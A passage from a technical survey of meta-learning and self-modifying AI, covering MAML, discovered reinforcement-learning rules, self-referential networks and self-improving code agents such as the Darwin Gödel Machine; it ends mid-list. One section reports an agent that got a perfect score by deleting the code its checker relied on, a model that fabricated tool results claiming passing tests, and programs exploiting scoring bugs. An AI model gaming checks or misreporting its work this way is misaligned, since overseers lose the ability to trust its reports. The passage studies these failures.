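Σ L(θ − α × gradient of L at θ)

where the sum runs over the tasks. The best starting point can be far from the weights with the lowest average loss. Suppose a model has one weight, w. Its loss is w²/2 on task A and 9(w − 10)²/2 on task B, and α is 0.1. The average loss is lowest at w = 9, but one step from there leaves a total loss of 32.9, nearly all of it on task A. Starting at w = 1 leaves only 4.1. Task B's steep loss moves the weight most of the way to 10 in a single step, so it is better to start near the solution to the slower task.

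In one test, a model had to tell apart five kinds of object after seeing one labeled photograph of each. MAML got 48.7% right, compared with 28.9% for a conventionally pretrained model fine-tuned on the same photographs and 20% for guessing. These kinds of object were new to both models, so the result is evidence of transfer, though only to tasks of the same form.

Finn and colleagues used MAML to train a network to fit sine waves after a single gradient step, and the network kept improving when they gave it more steps. This is less surprising than it would be for a learned optimizer, because MAML learns only the starting weights, and every later step is ordinary gradient descent.

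The outer training was less reliable. When Antoniou, Edwards and Storkey (2018), in *How to train your MAML*, ran one version of MAML three times, two runs became unstable. They blame repeated multiplication during backpropagation through the inner steps, the same process that makes a learned optimizer's outer gradients explode. They tried several changes separately, then together, on a test with 20 handwritten characters and one example of each:

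| Change to MAML | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 91.3% |
| Count the loss after every inner step, not only the last | 91.5% |
| Ignore second derivatives for the first 50 epochs | 92.3% |
| Gradually lower the outer learning rate | 93.0% |
| Use separate normalization settings for each inner step | 95.4% |
| Learn a step size for each layer and inner step | 95.8% |
| All of these | 97.7% |

Different changes helped accuracy and stability most. Counting the loss after every step made training much more stable, because each step received direct feedback, but it barely affected accuracy. Ignoring second derivatives at first removes the repeated multiplication, and Antoniou and colleagues saw no exploding or vanishing gradients in runs that began this way. The accuracy gains are harder to judge because, in their experiments, unmodified MAML scored well below the 95.8% that Finn and colleagues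 had reported.

### How DeepMind discovered a reinforcement-learning rule

A reinforcement-learning rule determines what an agent predicts and how rewards change its behavior. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) reports that a rule learned entirely in toy environments achieved "non-trivial" performance on Atari video games.

DeepMind then scaled up the idea in DiscoRL, which it published in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe how the discovery worked:

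1. Many agents play in different environments. Each one outputs its action probabilities and some extra predictions that have no preassigned meaning.
2. A shared neural network, the meta-network, defines the loss for these outputs based on the agent's predictions and rewards.
3. Each agent updates its weights to reduce this loss.
4. Outer training works out how a change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' performance, then adjusts it to improve that performance.

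The meta-network started with random weights, so its first updates were useless. By the end, the extra predictions had acquired meanings of their own; some predicted large rewards, for example. DeepMind then froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents from scratch.

New agents trained with the version called Disco57 had an interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores) of 13.86 on 57 Atari games, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. Disco57 did better than earlier hand-designed rules, but it had been discovered on the same 57 games.

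The tests on other environments are therefore better evidence of transfer. Disco57 worked on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, without further outer training. DeepMind then added 46 training environments from ProcGen and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks, to discover Disco103. It tested both rules on a survival game, a dungeon game and a box-pushing puzzle that neither had encountered, and Disco103, which had the broader training, performed better. Oh and colleagues report that performance rose with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments and with the amount of experience. Going from 57 to 103 environments changed several of these at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

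### What outside tests found

DeepMind released Disco103, which allowed others to test it. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, compared it with DQN, a hand-designed deep Q-learning algorithm, on six tasks. Gaspard also discovered a new rule, called GREMLIN, using a similar method but only 16 artificial games, whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The table shows average scores for five agents per task, with higher being better:

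| Task | GREMLIN before outer training | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 beat DQN on only two tasks, and on Breakout it did little better than an untrained rule. Breakout is an Atari game of the kind used to discover the rule, so an unfamiliar game can't explain this result. But Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the game's memory instead of its images. They trained for only 4 million steps, while even the shortest-lived agents in DeepMind's discovery process trained for 20 million. The rule's advantage therefore depends on the setting, but the test doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

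GREMLIN is a clearer case of limited transfer. On four artificial games left out of its training, it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the six human-designed tasks, it closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between its own untrained version and DQN. The baselines differ slightly, but the drop is large. GREMLIN still beat its untrained version on every task, so it had learned something general, but it worked best on games like those it was trained on.

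### Do the rules last?

The learning rule GREMLIN kept working well beyond the length of its training runs. More than half of the agents used to discover it ran for only 100,000 steps, and none ran for more than a million. On Acrobot, where an agent must swing a jointed arm up to a target height, five new agents were still failing almost always after 500,000 steps. By 4 million steps, four of them had learned to reach the goal. The average score on LunarLander rose from −53 to 47 over the same period.

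The same happened when Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. Disco103 had been discovered using only single agents. In a navigation task, it trailed the hand-designed algorithm MAPPO after about 131,000 steps but was ahead after about a million.

Disco103 keeps an internal memory that changes with every update. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) found that this memory helped in a simple game of catching a falling ball, rather than accumulating harmful errors that might make the rule drift in long runs. The final score was 0.974 with the memory working normally, 0.951 when Luo froze it after 400 updates and 0.790 when Luo reset it to zero after every update. In a similar game, the memory also let the rule cope with rewards a thousand times smaller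 than normal.

These outside runs were all shorter than the shortest runs used to discover Disco103, so they can't show whether the rule would fail beyond 200 million steps, the length of the longest discovery runs. Oh and colleagues report that the rule still worked for larger agents trained on much more data than those used in discovery. This is the most direct evidence on whether the rule keeps working, and it is encouraging, but it comes from the rule's developers.

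### Learning from one's own future

As with learned optimizers, short inner runs can favor rules that bring quick gains at a later cost. Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, address this by making the learner's own later state the target:

1. The agent makes K updates under the current rule.
2. A copy of the agent continues for L − 1 more updates under the same rule, then takes one ordinary gradient step on the real objective. The result is the target.
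3. The outer optimizer changes the rule so that the agent would have been closer to the target after only K updates. It treats the target as fixed, so it never backpropagates through the extra steps.

If the later updates are useful, the rule learns to achieve their effect in fewer updates. But the rule helps produce its own target, so one might expect it to drift. Suppose each update moves a single weight by a distance s. With K = 1 and seven more updates under the same rule, the target is 8s from the start. To reach it in one update, the rule has to move the weight eight times as far. The next target is then 64s away, even if the weight is moving in the wrong direction.

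Flennerhag and colleagues saw this happen in a small grid world where the good and bad objects swapped roles every 100,000 steps. The learned part of the rule set how strongly training encouraged random behavior, which an agent needs after each swap to find out what has changed. When every step toward the target used the learned rule, a feedback loop pushed this encouragement to its maximum and performance collapsed. Training worked when the last of seven steps instead followed the real reward, with no bonus for randomness. That step kept training stable because its rewards came from the environment and not from the rule.

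They also applied the method to an Atari agent called STACX, which learns settings such as how much to value future rewards. The table shows median scores across 57 games, as a percentage of human performance:

| How the settings were learned | Median score |
| --- | --- |
| Original STACX | about 350% |
| Target one ordinary gradient step ahead, matching action probabilities | about 500% |
| The same, also matching predictions of future reward | about 520% |
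| The same, with three steps under the learned rule before the ordinary one | about 610% |

Only the last row involves a target that the learned rule helped to produce. Most of the improvement came from a better way of measuring and correcting the agent's updates. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 30% of the improvement to looking further ahead. They also tightened a limit on gradient size for the last row, so part of that 30% may be due to the tighter limit rather than to self-reference.

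This is evidence that a self-generated target can reduce short-sightedness, but it doesn't test transfer, because the agent learned its settings from scratch in each game.

### Five ways to find a rule

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared methods of finding learning rules. They trained a neural network as the rule, copied its behavior into a network of the same size or smaller, converted the network into a formula, or used a language model to propose rules as code. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, started from a hand-written algorithm and revised its proposals based on how earlier ones performed.

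The results depended on which part of the learning process they replaced:

| Learned part | On training tasks | On new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty on large policy changes | Language model worst | Language model best |
| Simple optimizer | Language model best | Language model best |
| Optimizer with many inputs, no memory | Language model and formula failed | Language model and formula failed |
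| Optimizer with many inputs and memory | Neural network strong | Language model better than the neural network |

The last row is the clearest example of overfitting to training tasks. The neural network did well on the tasks it was trained on but lost its advantage on others. The language model's best proposal was very similar to Adam, which people had already found to work on a wide range of problems. Goldie and colleagues also tuned the proposal's learning rate separately for each environment, including the new ones, which they didn't do for the neural network.

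The optimizer with memory may also illustrate the problem of long runs. It has to work throughout an agent's training, which can take tens of thousands of steps, but the networks that copied it learned from sequences of only 20 or 100 steps. They performed poorly even on the original training tasks. Goldie and colleagues conclude that long runs are too hard to copy, though they didn't test sequences long enough to confirm that length was the cause. Copying worked better for rules without memory and for one that used its memory for only 20 steps at a time, and it sometimes improved performance on new tasks.

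Outer training took so much compute that each rule comes from a single run. Testing each rule with 16 random seeds shows how consistently that rule trains agents, but another outer run might have produced a better or worse rule. The language-model results are also dated, since o3-mini is far weaker than the models available in late 2026. Newer models may not share its failure to use many inputs, but the need for a good starting algorithm comes from the search method.

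### Trained once, then frozen

Developers put most of these systems through outer training once, then froze the result. Luo and Li trained Disco103 further to produce 48 modified versions, but froze those too before testing them. Bootstrapped meta-learning comes closest to a self-referential loop because the rule keeps changing and helps set its own target, but the Adam optimizer still makes the changes.

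None of these experiments used a discovered rule to discover its successor. A flaw in a frozen rule can harm every agent it trains, but it can't grow from one version of the rule to the next. The experiments measure how well a rule transfers and how long it keeps working, so the gain of a loop in which rules improve rules is still unknown.

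## Can a network that rewrites its own weights stay stable?

A discovered learning rule such as Disco103 changes an agent's weights, but the rule's own weights stay frozen. Schmidhuber's 1993 paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* proposed a network that could change all of its weights while it ran, including the ones that determined the changes.

Every connection in this network has an address. The network can output an address to read that connection's weight as an input, or to add a number to the weight. It also receives its own errors as inputs, so in principle it can learn any computable way of turning errors into weight changes.

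Gradient descent still has to find good starting weights, and this made the design impractical. The training method tracks how every current weight depends on every starting weight, so a network with 1,000 connections has to update a million numbers at every time step. Schmidhuber also expected many local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck because every small change makes the loss worse. He called the paper a thought experiment and reported no test runs.

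### A matrix that computes its own update

Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, made the idea practical by changing the whole matrix at once instead of one weight at a time. At each step, the weight matrix W receives an input x and produces four outputs:

y, k, q, β = W φ(x)

Here y is the network's answer, k is a key, q is a query and β sets a learning rate. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive ones that add up to 1. The matrix then processes its own key and query:

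v̄ = W φ(k)

v = W φ(q)

Finally, it changes itself:

new W = W + σ(β) × (v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The function σ keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊗ means the outer product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in another, so two short lists can specify a change to every weight in the matrix. The update moves the matrix's response to the key toward its response to the query.

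The matrix is self-referential because v and v̄ cover all of its outputs, not only the answer. Each update therefore also changes how the matrix produces its next key, query and learning rate. In practice, Irie and colleagues used four learning rates, one for each part of the matrix.

Ordinary gradient descent still trains the starting values of W, and the network returns to them at the beginning of each episode. The matrix controls its own weights only between these resets.

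The equations don't guarantee stability. Suppose φ(k) is (0.75, 0.25), φ(q) is almost exactly (1, 0) and σ(β) is 0.6. If the matrix kept producing this key and query, the difference v − v̄ would grow by 7.5% per step, or about 37-fold in 50 steps. Outer training should discourage such growth, but only if it shows up during the training runs.

### Does self-reference improve the results?

The closest comparison is DeltaNet, which uses a similar update but keeps two sets of weights. One set stays fixed during a run and generates changes to the other, so DeltaNet can change what it computes but not how it makes those changes.

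Irie and colleagues compared the two on image classification and games. In the few-shot tests, a network saw one or five labeled examples of each of five classes, then classified a new image. In the switching tests, it classified a stream of images and received each correct label one step late. Partway through, the stream changed without warning from handwritten characters (Omniglot) to photographs (Mini-ImageNet), or the reverse. In the game test, one network learned six games and then played new levels.

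| Test | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Characters, one example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Photographs, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Photographs, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Photographs, after a switch from characters | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Photographs, before a switch to characters | 50.7% | 53.5% |
| Characters, after a switch from photographs | 92.2% | 92.9% |
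| Characters, before a switch to photographs | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| Six games, new levels (score) | 18.6 | 20.0 |

Irie and colleagues interpret the 53.3% as a sign of rapid adaptation to a new task. However, the self-referential matrix had nearly the same lead on photographs when they came first, before the task had switched. Its advantage on photographs must come mostly from something else, such as coping better with delayed labels. Its lead on characters grew from 0.1 to 0.7 points when they came second, which is a slight hint of better adaptation.

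The difference in game scores is smaller than the variation between runs and sets of levels, and DeltaNet scored slightly higher on the levels used in training. Both networks scored higher than the same network with self-modification switched off, which scored 15.3. Changing weights during a game therefore helped, but there is little evidence that it mattered whether the network could also change how it updated them.

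The games provide some evidence of stability. Irie and colleagues were unsure whether the matrix would remain stable over whole episodes, which tended to get longer as the agent improved. It did, even though gradient descent traced the effects of each change over only 50 steps. When they reset the matrix every 50 steps, the network's score fell to 16.1, so it evidently relied on changes built up over longer periods.

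Outer training was less reliable. In many configurations of the switching task, both kinds of network failed to learn from the delayed labels, and a large enough batch was crucial. In the few-shot tests, some runs never rose above the 20% accuracy expected from guessing.

### Hope: memories that set their own targets

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) applies self-modification to language models in an architecture called Hope. Hope has several memories, which are small networks whose weights change as the model reads. One stores content, and the others produce keys, values, a learning rate and a retention factor that sets how much of the old memory each update keeps.

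A memory normally learns to return a given value when it receives a given key. In Hope, each memory first processes the value and then learns to return the result. The system therefore helps set its own target, as in bootstrapped meta-learning. Gradient descent again trains the starting state of every memory.

With 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and reasoning tests. Titans, an earlier design whose memory also learns as it reads, scored 56.8%, and a standard transformer scored 53.4%. The transformer remained better at recalling details from its input.

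The average fell from 58.1% to 55.1% when Behrouz and colleagues kept the part that produces values fixed during reading, and to 56.9% when they instead fixed the part that produces keys. This is better evidence that self-modification helps than the comparison with DeltaNet, because each test changed only one component.

Hope also contains blocks of ordinary weights that update at different speeds. Many of its results on continual learning, such as learning two new languages one after the other, come from adding only these blocks, and not the self-modifying memories, to existing Llama models, so those results don't show whether self-modification helps a model retain what it learns. Behrouz and colleagues state that catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning erases old knowledge, remains unsolved.

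### How the feedback blows up

In September 2026, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, applied Hope's update to image recognition and found that it made training unstable. They used the simplest version, in which each memory is a matrix M:

new M = M(αI − ηkkᵀ) − η(Mk − Mv)kᵀ

Here α is the retention factor, η is the step size, k is the key, v is the value and I is the identity matrix. The product kkᵀ is the outer product of the key with itself. The term Mv is the target that the memory made for itself, and Mk is its current response to the key. Collecting the terms gives

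new M = M × [αI − η(2k − v)kᵀ]

Every update multiplies the old memory by the matrix in brackets. If this matrix enlarges the memory, the growth can compound, because the larger memory produces the quantities used in later updates.

A simple case shows how. Suppose the key always has length 1 and the value is always its exact opposite, v = −k. Then 2k − v is 3k, and each update multiplies the memory's response to the key by

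α − 3η

With a retention factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.7, each update multiplies the response by 0.9 − 2.1 = −1.2, so the response changes sign and grows by 20% every time. After 50 updates, it is about 9,000 times its original size.

More generally, an update can enlarge the memory whenever

η × |k| × |2k − v| > 1 + α

where the bars denote length. In the example, the left side is 2.1 and the right side is 1.9. Real keys and values change from step to step, so the growth would be less regular. If the value equaled the key, the same step would multiply the response by only 0.2. The danger in the example comes from a large step combined with a strong disagreement between key and value.

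### Capping the step

Peng and colleagues limit the step in two ways. A soft cap first calculates a limit from the disagreement between the key and the value:

L = (1 − α) / |k − v|

capped step = L × (1 − e^(−η/L))

The formula leaves a small step almost unchanged and reduces a large one to about L. In the example, |k − v| is 2, so L is 0.1/2 = 0.05, and the cap reduces the step from 0.7 to almost exactly 0.05. Each update now multiplies the response to the key by 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75, so the response shrinks instead of growing.

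The cap does little when the key and value match, but a large step can still make the updates unstable if retention is low. With v = k, |k| = 1, a retention factor α of 0.1 and a step of 1.5, each update would multiply the response by −1.4. A second limit, the spectral clamp, keeps the step at or below 2α/|k|². Here it reduces the step to 0.2, which changes the multiplier to −0.1.

Together, the two limits ensure that no memory grows while the network processes an image. The clamp keeps the effect of the retained part at or below α, and the cap keeps the effect of the self-generated part below 1 − α, so their sum is below 1. The gain in the error equation therefore stays below 1, whatever the memories produce.

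Because the guarantee only lets the memory shrink, the memory fades over long runs unless α is very close to 1, and making it last longer means learning more slowly. At α = 0.9, a part of the memory unrelated to the current key keeps only 0.5% of its strength after 50 updates. Raising α to 0.999 preserves about 95%, but if the key and value disagree as strongly as in the example, the cap then limits the step to 0.0005.

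Peng and colleagues tested these choices on a small model that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories:

| Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full model | 82.3% |
| No soft cap | Diverged early in training |
| Hard limit in place of the soft cap | 81.8% |
| No spectral clamp | 82.3% |
| Only the content memory changes during an image | 81.7% |
| Memories affect the next update at every position, not every row | 82.4% |

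The soft cap was essential. A network's initial step size is about 0.017, far below the 0.7 in the example, but training can increase it. With the hard limit, about half of the updates after training would otherwise have exceeded that limit. The spectral clamp changed only 0.0044% of updates in the full model. The clamp is necessary for the proof but made no measurable difference to accuracy.

Self-modification raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over a model in which only the content memory changed. To save time, the standard model calculates keys, values and step sizes from memories that it refreshes only after each row of 14 image positions. Refreshing them at every position made the feedback much tighter, but it raised accuracy by only 0.1 points and cut the model's speed to about a third.

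It isn't clear why VisionHOPE needed the cap for images when Hope's language models trained without it. The design of their memories might explain this, since Hope's were two-layer networks with a path that passes the input straight through and VisionHOPE's were plain matrices, but no experiment tests that difference on its own.

### Can a self-modifying network do anything new?

Many networks that never change their weights still have a memory. A recurrent network, for example, passes a list of numbers from each step to the next. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) argue in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* that such a network can do anything a self-modifying one can.

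The argument is that a large enough recurrent network can store a self-modifying network's weights in its memory and use its own fixed weights as an interpreter. At each step, it reads the stored weights, calculates the output the self-modifying network would produce, and writes back the changes that network would make. In the same way, a computer with an unchanging processor can run a program that rewrites itself. A self-modifying network can also imitate a recurrent one by leaving some of its weights unchanged. Self-reference therefore adds no expressive power if gradient descent finds the starting values in both cases.

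Tests of simple pattern recognition fit this argument. On parity, which requires tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, Behrouz and colleagues report perfect scores for Hope and for Irie and colleagues' matrix. DeltaNet scored 98% on one test set and 10% on the other. But an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with fixed weights, also had a perfect score, so the task doesn't require self-reference.

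The two designs may still differ in efficiency. A layer with 128 units has 128 activations, but a 128-by-128 weight matrix has 16,384 entries. A self-modifying network can use all of these entries as memory, whereas an ordinary recurrent network would need many more units to hold as many changing values. One design may also be easier to train.

The argument depends on an outside method to choose the starting weights. Without one, a network with fixed weights would keep whatever values it began with. A self-referential network can in principle change all its weights, so it suits systems that don't use outer gradient descent.

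### Undoing changes that don't pay

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, designed a system that changes its own policy during a single life without resets. The success-story algorithm decides which changes survive:

1. The system acts, and some of its actions change its policy. Before each change, it saves the part it is about to overwrite.
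2. At a checkpoint, it calculates its average reward per unit of time since the last surviving checkpoint. It compares this with the average since the checkpoint before that, or since the start if there isn't one.
3. If the more recent average is higher, the changes stay for now. If not, the system undoes everything it changed since the last surviving checkpoint, then repeats the comparison for the one before.

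Suppose a system has earned 10 points by time 100 and then makes change A. By time 200 it has 30 points and makes change B. At time 300 it has 45. It has earned 0.15 points per unit of time since B, but 0.175 since A, so it undoes B. It keeps A, because 0.175 is higher than its lifetime average of 0.15.

This method rolls back changes after judging each one by all the reward that follows it, including reward from later changes that it made possible. Time spent on learning also counts, so a change that takes too long to increase reward is undone.

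The weakness is that the system can evaluate its changes against only one history. If the tasks became harder after B, it may have undone a good change, and a lucky streak can lead it to keep a bad one. Schmidhuber and colleagues state that the algorithm guarantees neither steady improvement nor the best policy. In a random environment, no change can meet the rule for long, and a system that never changes itself also satisfies the rule.

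They built one version in which a hand-written procedure adjusted the policy after each success. They report that it greatly reduced search time on sequences of increasingly complex environments that the agent could only partly see. They also built a version that assembles its learning strategy from small instructions, so it can modify that strategy.

### Running the better versions more often

Kirsch and Schmidhuber keep a large collection of network versions instead of a single history. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, starts with one randomly initialized network that uses an update much like that of Irie and colleagues. The network runs for 1,000 steps, changing its own weights, and the method adds the resulting version to the collection. It then picks a version to run next, strongly favoring those with higher average reward. No gradient descent or other hand-written rule changes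 the weights.

The update also limits how fast the weights can grow. It squeezes the responses to between −1 and 1 before comparing them, so no weight can change by more than 2 in a step. The weights could still grow steadily, but not exponentially as in the VisionHOPE example. A version that damages itself earns little reward, so it rarely runs again.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried this on three small tasks:

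| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Choose between two slot machines, one of which always pays | Always chose the right one after about 40 self-modifications, no better than hill climbing |
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | Balanced it for about 100 steps and learned faster than hill climbing |
| Two slot machines that swap at random times | Adapted to the swaps, but only when the network received its reward as an input |

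Hill climbing here means making random changes to the weights and keeping the best result. Kirsch and Schmidhuber conclude from the pole-balancing task that the network learned to make better changes to itself. They may be right, but the network's changes may instead have suited the task better than random changes from the start. Having an early and a late version of the network modify the same policy would help distinguish these explanations.

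The third task shows that a network can learn to respond to feedback without anyone training it by gradient descent. But people still designed the selection procedure, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether that procedure counts as a minimal outer optimizer.

### How far this is from open-ended improvement

In most of these systems, the changes a network makes to itself don't last:

| System | Source of the starting weights or policy | When self-made changes disappear |
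| --- | --- | --- |
| Irie and colleagues' matrix | Gradient descent | At the end of an episode |
| Hope's self-modifying memories | Gradient descent | At the end of a text |
| VisionHOPE | Gradient descent | After each image |
| Success-story algorithm | People | When they fail to raise long-term reward |
| Fitness monotonic execution | Random numbers | When newer versions replace them |

In the first three, each reset discards whatever the network has learned about learning, along with any errors it has built up. Improvement from one episode to the next comes from gradient descent on tasks that people chose. The standard VisionHOPE model processes a photograph as a grid of 196 positions, so each of its memories gets only 196 updates per scan before it resets.

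Hope has run for much longer. After fine-tuning, it answered questions about texts of up to 10 million tokens, while Titans' performance dropped quickly beyond 1 million. Behrouz and colleagues mainly credit the blocks that update at different speeds. The test measured whether Hope could still find and use facts in the text, so it doesn't show that Hope became a better learner along the way.

Irie and colleagues likewise tested their matrix only on established tasks and left tests designed to measure self-improvement to future work. They also warn that nothing guarantees the matrix's changes to itself will preserve its training objective in the long run. The stability proof for VisionHOPE doesn't address this problem, because a memory can stay small while the network learns the wrong thing.

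The two systems without outer gradient descent can keep the changes they make to themselves, as can agents that edit their own source code. But fitness monotonic execution has only been shown to work on bandit (slot machine) problems and pole balancing, with networks of three layers and 32 hidden units. Like self-play in Go, it depends on a reward that the network can't alter.

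## Do agents that rewrite their own code keep improving?

An AI agent consists of a language model and a program around it that supplies tools, keeps notes and decides when to stop. Chen and colleagues call this program the harness. Most self-modifying agents change the harness and leave the model's weights fixed. A bad edit therefore can't damage what the model has learned, and restoring a copy of the old files undoes it. However, the fixed model limits how far the agent can improve.

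The idea of agents that rewrite their own code comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines* (2003). It can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is useful by its current standards. In practice, nobody can prove that a new search tool will help a language model fix bugs, so later systems test their changes instead.

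### A self-improving program from 2023

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a scoring function, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a separate puzzle, which was to work out from noisy examples which bits of a 10-bit string determine its label.

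With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds. With GPT-3.5 it fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more. The score also fell with Mixtral, an open-weight model, but more slowly. The starting score didn't predict which loop would improve, since GPT-3.5 started at 65% and GPT-4 at 61%.

One method GPT-3.5 suggested was to replace random bits of text in the code. Short puzzle solutions often still worked after this, but the longer improver was more likely to break, and STOP then used the broken improver to write the next one. STOP kept only one version at a time, so a bad round could lead to further decline.

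These models are long out of date, but two of the paper's warnings still apply. An improver that does better on the puzzle isn't necessarily better at improving itself. The loop can also exploit mistakes in the scoring code. Some programs returned their answers in an unexpected format and were scored as over 1,000% accurate.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, added an archive of past versions. Their first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with a command line and a basic file editor. Each round has five steps:

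1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents with high scores and few working offspring.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest candidates get another 140.
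5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

These are the numbers for SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. In step 1, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.100. One that solves 30% but has no offspring gets 0.119, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be chosen.

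After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents learned to replace a single passage instead of rewriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the gain. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, over 7 points more than on the full benchmark, while the first agent scored about 14% on both. The 50.0% on SWE-bench comes from tasks used in the search, so it may also be too high. o1 was also shown the benchmark's private tests when it made suggestions, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of memorized answers.

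They also ran versions of the system with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best version so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without an archive, the system made almost no progress, because every later version inherited each bad edit. Always choosing the best agent also did worse than sometimes choosing weaker ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. The success-story algorithm can also undo a harmful change, but an archive can keep a change that looks harmful at first and return to it later.

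### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In a side experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text, without running the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none of them.

To detect this, the harness added markers to the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, a checker flagged it as imitating a tool call. One agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage by deleting the code that added the markers, although it had been told not to change them. The fault remained, but the checker could no longer detect it. Another agent reduced the fault without cheating and scored 1.67 out of 2.

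Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that agents cheated more often when they could see the checking code. Hiding that code didn't stop the cheating completely, because the checker relied on evidence produced by other code that the agents could edit.

### Does a better agent make better agents?

Gains compound only if getting better at tasks also makes an agent better at improving agents. This was tested directly by the version in which the first agent made every edit, which finished 11 points behind the full system on SWE-bench and 10 points behind on Polyglot. Only 33% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 51% in the full system, which suggests that the improved agents were also better editors.

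However, the full system's SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while this version's cost about $10,000. Both ran for the same number of rounds, and some of the extra cost came from testing more working agents, but the comparison doesn't show how they would perform on the same budget. The SWE-bench results also seem to come from one run per version. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot were fairly consistent, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

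The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, selects parents by the pooled success rate of an agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 30 of 100, while agent B solves 8 of 20 and its descendants solve 55 of 100. A has the better score, but the pooled rates are 33% for A and 53% for B, so the search favors B. The pooled rate still doesn't measure editing skill alone, since B's descendants may do well because of the code they inherited.

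In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made more of the improvement process editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure sets what each agent works on. A hyperagent can rewrite this procedure too, and some added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had helped. Hyperagents evolved on robotics and paper reviewing were then good at producing agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. Nearly all of this benefit came from the part of the hyperagent that edits agents, not the part that solves tasks.

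This is the clearest evidence that such a system can learn to improve agents in general, because the skill carried over to a different kind of task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that they haven't shown that the system's improvement speeds itself up from round to round. People still designed the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

### Changing the evaluator along with the agent

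Those systems all keep their evaluator fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator evolve too, which could allow agents to improve at work that has no automatic test, such as writing papers. But the agent and its evaluator could drift together toward work that only the evaluator rates highly.

They guard against this by dividing the search into periods:

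1. Within a period, one frozen evaluator grades every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as human grades for proofs.
3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on those examples.
4. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

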